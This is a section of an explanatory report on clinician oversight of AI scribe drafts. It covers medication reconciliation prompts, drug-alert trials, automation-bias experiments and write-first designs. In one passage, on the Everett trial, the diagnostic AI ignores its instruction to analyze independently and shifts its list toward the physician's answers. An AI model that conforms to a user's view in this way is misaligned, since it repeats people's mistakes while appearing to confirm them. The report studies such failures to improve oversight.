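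Even six highlights may be too many for a clinician who has just finished a full clinic. Clinicians can respond to false alarms by ignoring all highlights, as the programmer did, and then they miss the correct ones too. Marking only a few severe, specific problems could work better than marking every kind of doubt, even if the program misses more of the minor errors.

Parambath and colleagues report that clinicians in the click-to-inspect study liked having no confidence indicators because they could read without interruption. The eye residents preferred to have indicators, but they were judging findings one at a time instead of reading a long summary. Readers' comfort is a poor guide to whether marks help, because a reader may need an interruption to notice a wrong dose. An interface could hide highlights until the clinician asks for them, but they would then have the same problem as source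 links.

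## Requiring clinicians to acknowledge changed medications

A clinician can ignore a highlight, but required acknowledgment makes them respond to differences in the patient's medications. Software compares the draft with the medication list in the health record, and the clinician can't sign the draft until they have answered a question about each difference.

### Why designers single out medications

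Medication errors can injure a patient directly. Someone who takes twice the intended dose of metoprolol may faint, and someone who restarts apixaban after a bleed may bleed again. Medications are also easier to check than most of a note, because the record lists them with separate fields for drug, dose and frequency, but has no such list for statements like "lungs clear".

AI drafts also seem weaker on medications than on most other topics. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 Belgian clinicians checked GPT-4o's summaries of 30 discharge letters item by item.

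| Clinicians' judgment | Medication items | All items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.8% | 77.5% |
| Information missing | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Irrelevant detail | 6.3% | 4.8% |
| Unsupported | 7.8% | 3.1% |

Most of the unsupported medication statements named the right drug but were wrong about whether the patient had started, stopped or changed it. In one case, the model labeled vitamin D "unchanged" even though it was on the admission list and not on the discharge list. The clinicians agreed least about this section, partly because some instructions to the model were ambiguous, so the 7.8% figure is rough.

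Medications were also the most common subject of physicians' safety-related comments about notes from real visits. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed comments that physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, sent about individual notes from an ambient scribe. Of the 390 safety-related comments, 72 (18.5%) were about medications, including misspelled drug names and wrong doses. The comments don't show how often errors occur, because 415 of the 470 physicians never sent one.

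Ontario's procurement agency gave AI scribe companies the same two simulated consultations. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 12 of the 20 scribes the agency approved recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. A consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) objects that the tests predate the current generation of scribes, so 12 in 20 may not be the current rate.

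### How the comparison works

The design has five steps:

1. A program extracts every drug in the draft with its dose, route (such as by mouth or by injection) and frequency.
2. It converts each name to a standard code, for example from RxNorm, a US vocabulary of drug names, so that a brand name and its generic equivalent match.
3. It reads the patient's active medication list and recent orders, including orders to stop a drug.
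4. It sorts the differences into four groups: added, changed, stopped and missing.
5. The interface shows the draft and the record side by side for each difference. The clinician corrects the draft, or confirms it and updates the list if necessary. The "sign" button works only after the last answer.

The table applies the fourth step to the invented patient.

| Group | In the draft | In the record | Invented patient |
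|---|---|---|---|
| Added | The drug is present | No order for it | None |
| Changed | The drug is present | An active order with a different dose, route or frequency | Metoprolol, 50 mg in the draft and 25 mg in the order |
| Stopped | The drug appears as current, or the draft leaves out the stop | A recent order to stop it | Apixaban |
| Missing | The drug is absent | An active order | None |

The metoprolol error is easier to detect than the missing apixaban, which the program catches only because it also checks orders to stop a drug. The hospital took apixaban off the active list and the draft doesn't mention it, so a program that compared only the list and the draft would find no discrepancy. The designer also has to decide how far back the program should look. If it went back several years, clinicians would have to acknowledge every course of antibiotics the patient had finished in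 that time.

"Lungs clear" and "denies chest pain" don't trigger a question because neither is about a medication. The doctor can check both from memory, so this gap matters less. The design covers the two faults that a doctor relying on memory is likely to miss, including the omission.

The program doesn't need a language model to read the medication list. Pator (2026), in *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, asked five models to list the active drugs in the structured records of 200 synthetic patients. The largest model got 196 lists exactly right from the raw data, but when it read the same orders as a timeline, it got no drugs right for 25 patients. Smaller models left out more drugs once a patient had more than about seven to ten, and those patients probably need the comparison most. Each order in these records had a label such as "active" or "stopped", so an ordinary database query would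 have found every active drug. A language model is useful for the first step, because the draft is prose.

### Where matching fails

Drug names vary even within one record. Pator scored the models by exact match, which treats "Metformin 500 MG Oral Tablet" and "metformin 500mg" as different. In a medication comparison, exact matching would produce two false questions, one about an added drug and one about a missing drug. Standard codes should prevent most such errors, including a strict checking program's failure to match Zestril with lisinopril.

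Combination pills are harder to check. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on simulated medication histories, and 10 of its 16 errors in drug names, strengths and forms involved combination products. For example, it recorded dutasteride/tamsulosin as solifenacin/tamsulosin. A program that compares ingredients would detect the swap. But if the list has dutasteride and tamsulosin as separate entries and the draft correctly names the combined pill, a program that compares whole products would report two missing drugs and one added drug even though nothing has changed.

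Some instructions don't fit into fields for dose and frequency. For example, a patient coming off a steroid may lower the dose every few days, and a program could match the starting dose but miss the later reductions. Physicians in San Francisco complained that the scribe's instructions for tapering a drug lacked detail.

Garbled names are less of a problem. In the Dutch cardiology clinic, the scribe turned the heart drug nebivolol into a phrase meaning "patient reports no fun", according to *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. The program would find no drug in that phrase, but it would show nebivolol as missing if the drug was on the patient's active list.

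The most serious failure occurs when the clinic's medication list is outdated. Suppose the hospital lowered a patient's metoprolol to 25 mg but the list still shows 50 mg. If the draft also has 50 mg, the system finds no difference and doesn't prompt the doctor. If the draft has the correct 25 mg, the prompt may lead the doctor to replace it with the old dose. It would help to show the date of each list entry and to ask which dose the patient takes now instead of whether to accept the dose on the list.

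### What current products do

Some products have parts of this design. According to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*, a feature called Ambient Ordering identifies orders mentioned during a visit and queues them for the clinician to verify, edit and sign. The clinician therefore has to act on each new prescription, but doing so doesn't check the note. If the scribe transcribed a dose incorrectly, the same error could be in both the order and the note.

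Ambience Healthcare, another scribe company, uses the chart earlier in the process. The company's *Expanding Chart Awareness Across the Ambience Intelligence Platform* describes software that uses a patient's medication history, laboratory results and earlier notes as well as the conversation. In May 2026, the company extended this to hospital documents from admission through discharge, according to Diagnostics World News' *Ambience Healthcare Expands Chart-Aware Intelligence to Full Inpatient Workflow* (2026).

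Drafting software that reads the order for 25 mg may never write 50 mg. However, comparing the draft with the medication list becomes less informative, because a draft that takes its doses from the list will match it even when the list is wrong. The conversation with the patient is then the only independent source, so the program would also need to compare the list with the transcript.

It is unclear whether any commercial scribe compares the finished draft with the medication list and blocks the signature until the clinician resolves every difference.

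### A hard stop that worked and a required reason that didn't

No published trial appears to have tested whether required acknowledgment helps clinicians catch medication errors in AI drafts. The nearest evidence comes from alerts that appear when a clinician orders a risky drug. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran two randomized trials of such alerts, both beginning in August 2006.

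The first was about warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people taking warfarin. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the alert as a nearly hard stop. If a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already on the other, a window blocked the order. To go ahead, the clinician had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, a pharmacist followed the hospital's usual practice of phoning the clinician about the risk.

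The second trial tested a milder alert for warfarin and anti-inflammatory painkillers, another pair that can cause bleeding. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in DecenTrialz's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, prescribers had to pause and enter a specific reason before overriding the alert. The control group got a commercial alert that required no response. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) report the results in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*.

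| | Nearly hard stop | Required reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians in the trial | 1,971 | 1,963 |
| Control group | Phone call from a pharmacist | Alert without a required response |
| Did not reorder the drug, with the new alert | 57% of 194 alerts | 25% of 464 alerts |
| Did not reorder the drug, control group | 13.5% of 148 cases | 28% of 560 alerts |

The hard stop cut the share of reorders from 86.5% to 43%. Requiring a reason had no detectable benefit. The adjusted odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with this requirement, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.69 to 2.16, so a modest benefit remains possible.

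The trials' results may have differed because one alert took more effort to get past, though the trials also differed in the drugs and the control groups. Calling the pharmacy takes effort, so a clinician has to want the order enough to make the call, while typing a reason takes seconds. Required acknowledgment of an AI draft is much more like typing a reason, because the clinician can always answer and move on.

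The hard stop's success had a cost. The university's ethics board had first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group such a promising alert. After about six months, the same board ended the trial because of four patients in the alert group:

- One got the antibiotic three days late.
- One was critically ill and did not get the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- One got warfarin a day late.
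- One got warfarin three days late.

Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm. But the alert appeared for only 52 patients, so it interfered with the treatment of about one in 13. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the alert's benefits outweighed this interference, since nobody had reviewed how many patients suffered bleeds from taking both drugs.

### How often clinicians override drug alerts

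In the second trial, clinicians reordered the drug after roughly three quarters of the alerts, whether or not they had to give a reason. Alerts about drugs and laboratory results did no better in a Denver primary care clinic. Steele, Eisert and colleagues (2005), in *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior*, found that when a patient had an abnormal result relevant to the drug, the share of orders clinicians abandoned rose from 5.6% before the alerts began to 10.9% afterward, so they still completed about nine in ten.

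A doctor may have good reason to override a drug interaction alert, prescribe both drugs and monitor the patient. But Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) warn in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that large numbers of alerts can lead physicians to override the important ones along with the unimportant ones. *Provider and pharmacist responses to warfarin drug–drug interaction alerts* links alert fatigue and overrides with harm to patients on warfarin.

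Much of the research on prescribing alerts is weak. Only two of the 13 randomized trials in the systematic review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* concealed which group the next participant would join. The Pennsylvania trials are more informative than most, but they measured orders, not whether clinicians detected errors.

### What happens when an alert is missing or wrong

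A medication comparison will sometimes miss an error or question a correct dose. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested how people react to both kinds of mistake. They gave 120 senior medical students in Australia nine fictional patients and a list of drugs to prescribe for each. Every list included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. The students had no alerts for three patients and correct alerts for another three. For the remaining three, the software failed to warn about the dangerous drug and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

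| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drugs missed | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Safe drugs wrongly left out | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students caught over 90% of errors when a correct alert warned them about a specific drug, compared with about half without alerts. This is the best evidence in favor of the medication comparison.

The last column gives the evidence against it. When the software gave no warning about the dangerous drug, students missed it far more often than when they had no software. They also followed nearly two thirds of the false alarms, although the researchers had told them to double-check alerts and the alert window gave access to a standard drug reference. A doctor who is asked a question based on an outdated list could likewise change a correct dose to a wrong one.

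These figures give a rough break-even point, by the same arithmetic as for highlights. Alerts raised the detection of errors they covered by 40.8 percentage points, and incorrect alerts lowered detection by 28.7 points. The share of medication errors that the program must catch for the overall detection rate to rise is therefore

28.7 / (40.8 + 28.7) = 0.41

A program that found more than about 41% of the medication errors would do more good than harm. The true threshold may be lower, because each missing alert in the experiment came with a false alarm about another drug. Students who had dealt with the false alarm may have thought they had found the problem and stopped looking. The students also had little experience of prescribing, and their mistakes couldn't hurt anyone.

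Lyell and colleagues report that earlier attempts to reduce automation bias, including training and prompts to verify, had little success. Some people accept wrong advice even after they have opened the information that contradicts it, which the researchers call "looking but not seeing". A tired doctor could make the same mistake with both metoprolol doses on the screen.

### From drug alerts to AI drafts

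Requiring acknowledgment may work better for drafts than for drug alerts. A drug alert challenges a decision the clinician has just made and may have good reasons for, whereas a medication comparison checks text that a machine wrote, so the clinician has no decision to defend. The comparison also raises a more concrete question. If the draft lists 50 mg and the order lists 25 mg, the clinician can look up the answer or ask the patient, while a warning about bleeding requires a judgment about risk.

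A hard stop should be safer here too, because blocking the signature on a visit note usually delays only paperwork, while blocking an order can keep a patient from getting a drug. Discharge summaries are an exception, because the next doctor may be waiting for one. An emergency override would cover these cases, as long as the software kept the unanswered questions visible to the next reader.

Doctors would have to respond to medication changes in drafts far more often than clinicians met the hard stop in Pennsylvania. The 55 clinicians who triggered that hard stop saw it an average of three or four times each in six months. Even so, the share who responded as intended was highest in the first three months and then declined steadily. If a doctor signed 20 notes a day, each with three medication differences, the doctor would answer 60 questions a day. Most of the differences would have innocent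 explanations, such as a drug the doctor had just prescribed. After a week of confirming that the draft was right, the doctor might well click through the question about metoprolol without checking it.

Designers can slow doctors' habituation to these prompts by asking fewer questions. The program could skip vitamins and any drugs the doctor ordered during the visit, and require an answer only for differences that could cause serious harm. It could also make the doctor choose between "25 mg" and "50 mg", without a preselected answer or a button that confirms everything at once. Choosing a dose takes no longer than clicking "OK" but requires the doctor to read both doses. It requires less thought than steps that force the doctor to reason about the change. Whether it would hold a doctor's attention for months is unknown.

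Regulators may require much less than an acknowledgment of each changed medication. Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had reviewed an AI note, and the auditor general recommended that scribe companies make this confirmation mandatory. The procurement agency agreed to work with vendors on whether this is feasible. A single confirmation for the whole note would be easy to build and would record who accepted responsibility, but it would not show the doctor that the two metoprolol doses differ.

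## Writing or answering first, then seeing the AI text

Staged reveal hides the AI draft until the clinician has recorded something of their own, which could be a whole note, a one-line assessment or the answer to a question. The clinician then has an independent judgment to compare with the draft. This takes more effort than confirming a changed dose with one click, which a doctor can do with hardly any thought.

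The design is meant to counter anchoring, people's tendency to shift their own answer toward the first one they see. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists. Someone who commits to an answer before seeing the AI text should be harder to sway.

Suppose the invented patient's doctor types "chest pain on stairs, continue metoprolol" before the draft appears. The draft's "denies chest pain" then contradicts what the doctor just wrote. "Lungs clear" might also stand out, because the doctor recorded no lung examination. The wrong metoprolol dose will probably go unnoticed unless the doctor also wrote down a dose and remembered it correctly.

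A doctor who knows that the hospital stopped apixaban would probably mention this first, then notice that the draft leaves it out. Staged reveal can therefore expose an omission, which source links and most flags can't do, but only if the clinician already has the fact in mind. Clinicians often seem not to have it in mind, since more than half of the handwritten notes by emergency physicians in Seoul lacked the same items that the AI drafts had left out.

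### The experiment behind the idea

Long before language models, medicine used forcing steps such as checklists, diagnostic time-outs and requirements that doctors rule out an alternative diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether similar steps would reduce overreliance on AI. Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor.

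A simulated AI gave advice that was right for 75% of the meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different ingredient. Participants worked under two of these six conditions (or under one of them and an exploratory design that the paper doesn't report):

- They got no AI advice.
- They saw the advice at once, with an explanation.
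- They saw the advice and explanation at once, with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure.
- They saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- They waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- They gave their own answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

The last three are forcing steps, and the last one is staged reveal. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove. The third row is calculated from the first two, using the fact that a quarter of the suggestions were wrong.

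| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people without any AI did much better on the same meals, with 49% correct, so bad advice still lowered accuracy substantially even with a forcing step.

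The experiment is also weaker evidence for staged reveal than its reputation suggests. The three forcing steps didn't differ significantly, so answering first had no proven advantage over waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button. Participants saw only three wrong suggestions under each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Overall accuracy did not improve, because participants with forcing steps seem to have rejected slightly more good advice. Their calculated accuracy was 19 percentage points higher when the AI was wrong and about five points lower when it was right. At those rates, a forcing step would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time (5 / (19 + 5)). The five-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be due to chance. In a health record, one missed major error can matter more than several needless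 edits, so a hospital might accept the loss.

This experiment gives only limited evidence that users dislike the designs that protect them best, though people often cite it as proof. In the direct comparison, which used five-point scales, participants rated systems with forcing steps as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64), but they found the task no harder. They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system (3.62 compared with 3.78), though both differences could be due to chance. The evidence for a trade-off comes mainly from correlations, in which participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. That could mean people dislike being made to think, or that people who trust an AI tend to follow it.

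Buçinca and colleagues also found that the results depended on how much participants enjoyed demanding mental work. In the half who enjoyed it less, forcing steps cut the share who followed wrong advice from 50% to 37%, which was not a significant change. In the half who enjoyed it more, the share fell from 77% to 57%. This half also trusted and liked the forcing steps significantly less than immediate advice. If physicians resemble this half, staged reveal might work well for them but still annoy them.

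### Experts who answered first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists, who, unlike laypeople choosing ingredients, have a professional routine that the design could disrupt. They examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings first and could revise them after seeing the AI's.

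When the AI marked a finding as present, the radiologists who saw the mark right away reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The gap came mostly from findings not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings it almost disappeared (67% compared with 65%), perhaps because the radiologists looked harder at those regardless of what the AI showed.

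Answering first helped radiologists when the AI was wrong and hurt slightly when it was right. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, those who answered first were correct 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who didn't. When the AI was right, those who answered first were correct 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the other group. Overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups, and 19 radiologists are too few to confirm differences this small.

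The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgments. Those 70 were about 5% of the judgments that conflicted with the AI. They avoided the AI's errors largely because they ignored the AI, even though it was more accurate than they were. They also rated it as less useful. A clinician who writes first could treat an AI draft the same way and ignore a correct fact missing from their own note.

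Physicians in a later trial were much more willing to revise. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases to diagnose with a customized version of GPT-4. They randomly assigned 27 physicians to have access to the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered with ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted their answers into the AI and decided whether to change them.

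| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after seeing the AI | 82% |
| Physicians who used the AI from the start | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The difference between 82% and 85% could easily be due to chance. But physicians who used the AI from the start scored significantly higher (by 8.9 points, p = 0.026) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care most directly. This is evidence against staged reveal, at least for this task.

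This result may not carry over to visit notes. In a written case, the physician and the AI have the same information, and here the AI used it better than the average physician did. A doctor who has just seen a patient knows things that no recording contains, such as whether the lung examination took place. A first judgment is most useful when it draws on information the AI lacks, so writing first is more likely to help with a visit note than with a written case, and probably less likely to help with a summary of a chart the clinician has never read.

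After the physicians who answered first saw the AI's response, their scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They revised much more than the radiologists did, which may be due to how the software presented disagreements. The AI listed where its assessment and the physician's agreed and differed, with comments on each, and the physician then had to keep or change the original answers. The radiologists saw only marks and percentages beside each finding. The tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure, but when the AI text appears second, displaying the conflicts ("you wrote chest pain on stairs, the draft denies chest pain") seems likely to work better than leaving the clinician to find them.

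In the trial, the AI also often failed to analyze cases independently before considering the physician's answers, although Everett and colleagues had instructed it to. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first. When the AI went first, its list included all three of the diagnoses that a physician working alone had given for the same case only 3% of the time. An AI that shifts toward the physician's view will repeat the physician's mistakes and appear to confirm them. For a visit note, the software can easily avoid this by writing the draft before the clinician types anything, storing it, and revealing it afterward.

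### The Yale trial

The closest test with clinical notes took place at Yale School of Medicine in May 2025. Talwalkar and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe on Medical Student Objective Structured Clinical Examination Notes*. All 104 first-year students interviewed and examined an actor playing a patient, then had 48 hours to write a note without the AI scribe's draft. The scribe, made by Abridge, produced a separate note from each visit's recording. After handing in their notes, 47 students who had volunteered received the scribe's version and had another 48 hours to revise their own.

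Eight trained fourth-year students scored ten sections of each note, rating each component as unacceptable (0), partially acceptable (50) or fully acceptable (100). The same rater scored both of a student's notes without knowing they were a pair. The table shows average scores for six of the sections.

| Section | Student's own note | Revised after seeing the AI note |
|---|---|---|
| Chief complaint | 69.1 | 59.6 |
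| History of present illness | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| Adverse drug reactions | 90.8 | 86.5 |
| Physical findings | 92.2 | 88.7 |
| Assessment | 79.3 | 78.7 |
| Plan of care | 81.9 | 76.6 |

Scores barely changed in most sections, though nine of the ten averages fell slightly. The clearest drop (P = .05) was in the chief complaint, the short statement of why the patient came. The number of students with a fully acceptable chief complaint fell from 21 of 47 before revision to 16 afterward, and the number with an unacceptable one rose from three to seven.

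The scribe probably caused this. Full marks required the duration of the symptom, and only eight of the 47 AI notes (17%) included it in that section. Some students seem to have replaced a complete line of their own with a shorter one from the AI. If so, writing their own line first did not stop them from accepting a worse one, which is what staged reveal is supposed to prevent.

The evidence for this result is weak, however, because the researchers tested ten sections without correcting for the number of tests. If the AI note had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one P value of .05 or lower would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The loss may also have been harmless, because a duration missing from the chief complaint can still appear in the history of present illness, where scores did not fall.

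Nine of the 12 students with the lowest scores in the trial improved, but this is weak evidence that the AI note helped weaker writers. Eight of the 12 with the highest scores got worse, and both changes would be expected even if the note did nothing. A student who scores unusually low on one note has often had some bad luck and will tend to do better on the next, while a student near the maximum score can fall much further than they can rise. Talwalkar and colleagues give both explanations.

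They also suggest that writing first may have preserved the students' reasoning and limited anchoring. The trial can't show this, because no group saw the AI note first. Students who began with the AI note might have written worse notes, or equally good ones in less time. No group revised its notes without AI either, so even the small changes could have come from taking a second look. The error detection rate is unknown because nobody counted the errors in the AI notes.

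The survey afterward was more encouraging about omissions, with 26 of the 47 students agreeing that the AI note had left out important details. They could compare it with their own notes, and a student who had started from the AI draft might have had more trouble seeing what was missing. Still, 31 students thought the AI note would be helpful as a first draft before writing their own, the reverse of the trial's order.

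### Asking questions instead of requiring a note

Answering a question takes less time than writing a note. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering questions about an AI's plan would help people judge the text it produced. Each of the 214 participants did five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews or tidying up city council minutes. For each task, the AI produced a plan of four to six steps and a draft based on that plan.

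Participants saw the plan and the draft and rated how ready both were for use. They then answered the questions, rated the text again and wrote feedback. The experiment therefore tests a forcing step between reading a draft and accepting it, similar to a question that a doctor must answer before signing, rather than a staged reveal.

Participants were in one of four groups:

- The assumptions group (45 people) chose a step of the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted there, from a list or in their own words.
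- The what-if group (50) chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group (59) answered both kinds of question.
- A control group (60) just clicked "Proceed".

Three of the five tasks had a deliberate error in the plan that carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step and one had irrelevant steps. The researchers counted it as overreliance when a participant accepted a faulty draft in their feedback.

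Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons) but small (0.19 on a scale from 0, no association, to 1, perfect association). No other pair of groups differed significantly, so the assumptions question was not clearly better than no question. Part of the gap between the assumptions and what-if groups could come from the what-if question increasing overreliance, for example by drawing people's attention to a correct step.

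The paper's supplementary analysis makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, it gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy, at 33%, compared with 42% for the group given both questions, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group. This is the opposite of the main result, although Ghosh and colleagues describe the two as consistent. The order of task difficulty is also reversed, with faulty drafts easier to judge than sound ones. A possible explanation for both reversals is that the supplementary analysis counted wrong judgments as right ones. If so, it would support the assumptions question. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment is weak evidence for either question.

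The assumptions question took little effort. Overall mental load did not differ significantly between the groups, and participants found the assumptions question less demanding than the two questions together. Answering both questions did not measurably reduce overreliance compared with any other group, yet participants rated the combination significantly more helpful than either question alone.

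According to the paper's summary, users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but their ratings of the two didn't differ significantly. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred the assumptions question and four the what-if question.

The interviews also suggest that a good question could address the main weakness of source links by getting people to use evidence they would otherwise leave unopened. Seven of the 12 participants had opened the source material only after the AI's text was on the screen. They often went back to it when they had to answer a question. One participant had skimmed a draft without knowing where to begin checking, but while naming an assumption noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information that wasn't in the source.

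For a visit note, an assumptions question might be "The draft assumes that the hospital did not change the metoprolol. Is that right?" This gives the doctor a reason to open the discharge summary. But in the experiment, GPT-4o wrote the questions, and a model that missed a dose change when drafting the note could easily leave it out of its questions too.

### Milder versions for the health record

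Few clinicians would agree to write every note twice, so a practical staged reveal must require less writing. One option is for the scribe to fill in the history and examination but leave the assessment blank, so that the doctor writes what they think is wrong and what to do about it. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* proposes a less demanding version, in which the scribe prompts physicians to confirm or refine key assessments instead of filling them in automatically.

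Leaving the assessment blank for the doctor to write keeps the AI from inventing a diagnosis. But if the AI's history wrongly includes "denies chest pain" and the doctor reads it first, the error may influence the assessment. To prevent this, the doctor would need to write the assessment before seeing any of the draft. A blank assessment also doesn't by itself ensure that the doctor checks the other sections.

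The software could also reveal the note one section at a time, which would stop a doctor from scrolling straight to the signature. This might also keep an error in one section from causing errors in later ones. If the doctor corrects the history to include chest pain, the model can write the assessment from the corrected version. However, a doctor who only reads each section as it appears has made no judgment beforehand. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which novice programmers reasoned through a solution step by step before seeing the AI's full code, and this was the most effective of the methods tested for keeping them engaged. Splitting up a note would not by itself require doctors to think before seeing each section.

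Replies to patients may be the best place to ask physicians for a quick judgment before they see the AI draft. The inbox could ask how urgently the patient needs care, with choices such as "emergency now", "visit today" and "advice only". In the simulation with 20 primary care physicians, only five corrected the draft that attributed symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis to a stomach virus. A physician who had to rate the urgency from the child's symptoms alone would at least have considered an emergency before reading calm, plausible advice about fluids. If the physician chose "emergency now", the software could withhold a draft that recommended rest at home.

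The Stanford team suggested that physicians name a few critical facts and have a program look for them in the summary. This would also work as a staged reveal if physicians named the facts before reading the summary. It suits long documents because physicians write a few facts instead of a page, and the program does the comparison.

No published trial appears to have tested whether any of these versions helps clinicians catch more errors in AI drafts. The Seoul study happened to have physicians write up each case by hand before editing the AI draft, but it had no group that edited first, so it provides very little evidence about whether the order matters.

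### What writing first costs

If a hospital required clinicians to write a full discharge note before seeing the AI draft, writing the note and then editing the draft would take about 101 seconds, nearly 50% longer than writing the note without AI. This is a rough estimate based on the median times in the Seoul study.

Editing saved 37.5 seconds per note, so answering a question first would still save time overall if it took less than that. A ten-second question would leave almost three quarters of the saving. The saving is based on medians from six physicians writing short notes, and it doesn't account for the time a physician might spend resolving a conflict between the answer and the draft, which would be worthwhile if the conflict was real.

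Answering first added little time in the experiments with experts. The veterinary radiologists took about 190 seconds per image on average in either order. In the diagnosis trial, physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer on cases that lasted over ten minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference rose to a statistically significant 92 seconds when the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, all in the group that had to answer first. But reading an image or diagnosing a case is mostly judgment, which the expert has to exercise either way, whereas much of the work in writing a note is typing, which the scribe is supposed to remove.

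Writing or answering first takes time, and AI drafts may not save much of it. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of ambient scribes, cites a large multisite study in which the scribes reduced documentation time only modestly. It also cites a study in which 70% of draft notes had at least one error, so skipping the check isn't a good way to save time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to change the decision. In a clinic, that could mean asking clinicians for their own judgment first when a patient has just left the hospital or sends a message about a new symptom, but not for a routine prescription renewal.

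The extra time spent writing before seeing the AI draft matters least in training, where writing the note is part of the education. Queen's Family Medicine's *Use of AI Scribes by Resident Trainees Policy* (2026) permits residents to use scribes under graduated circumstances, so a program could still require unaided notes early on. A doctor with 20 notes to finish after clinic needs that time, and will probably type the shortest answer that makes the draft appear.
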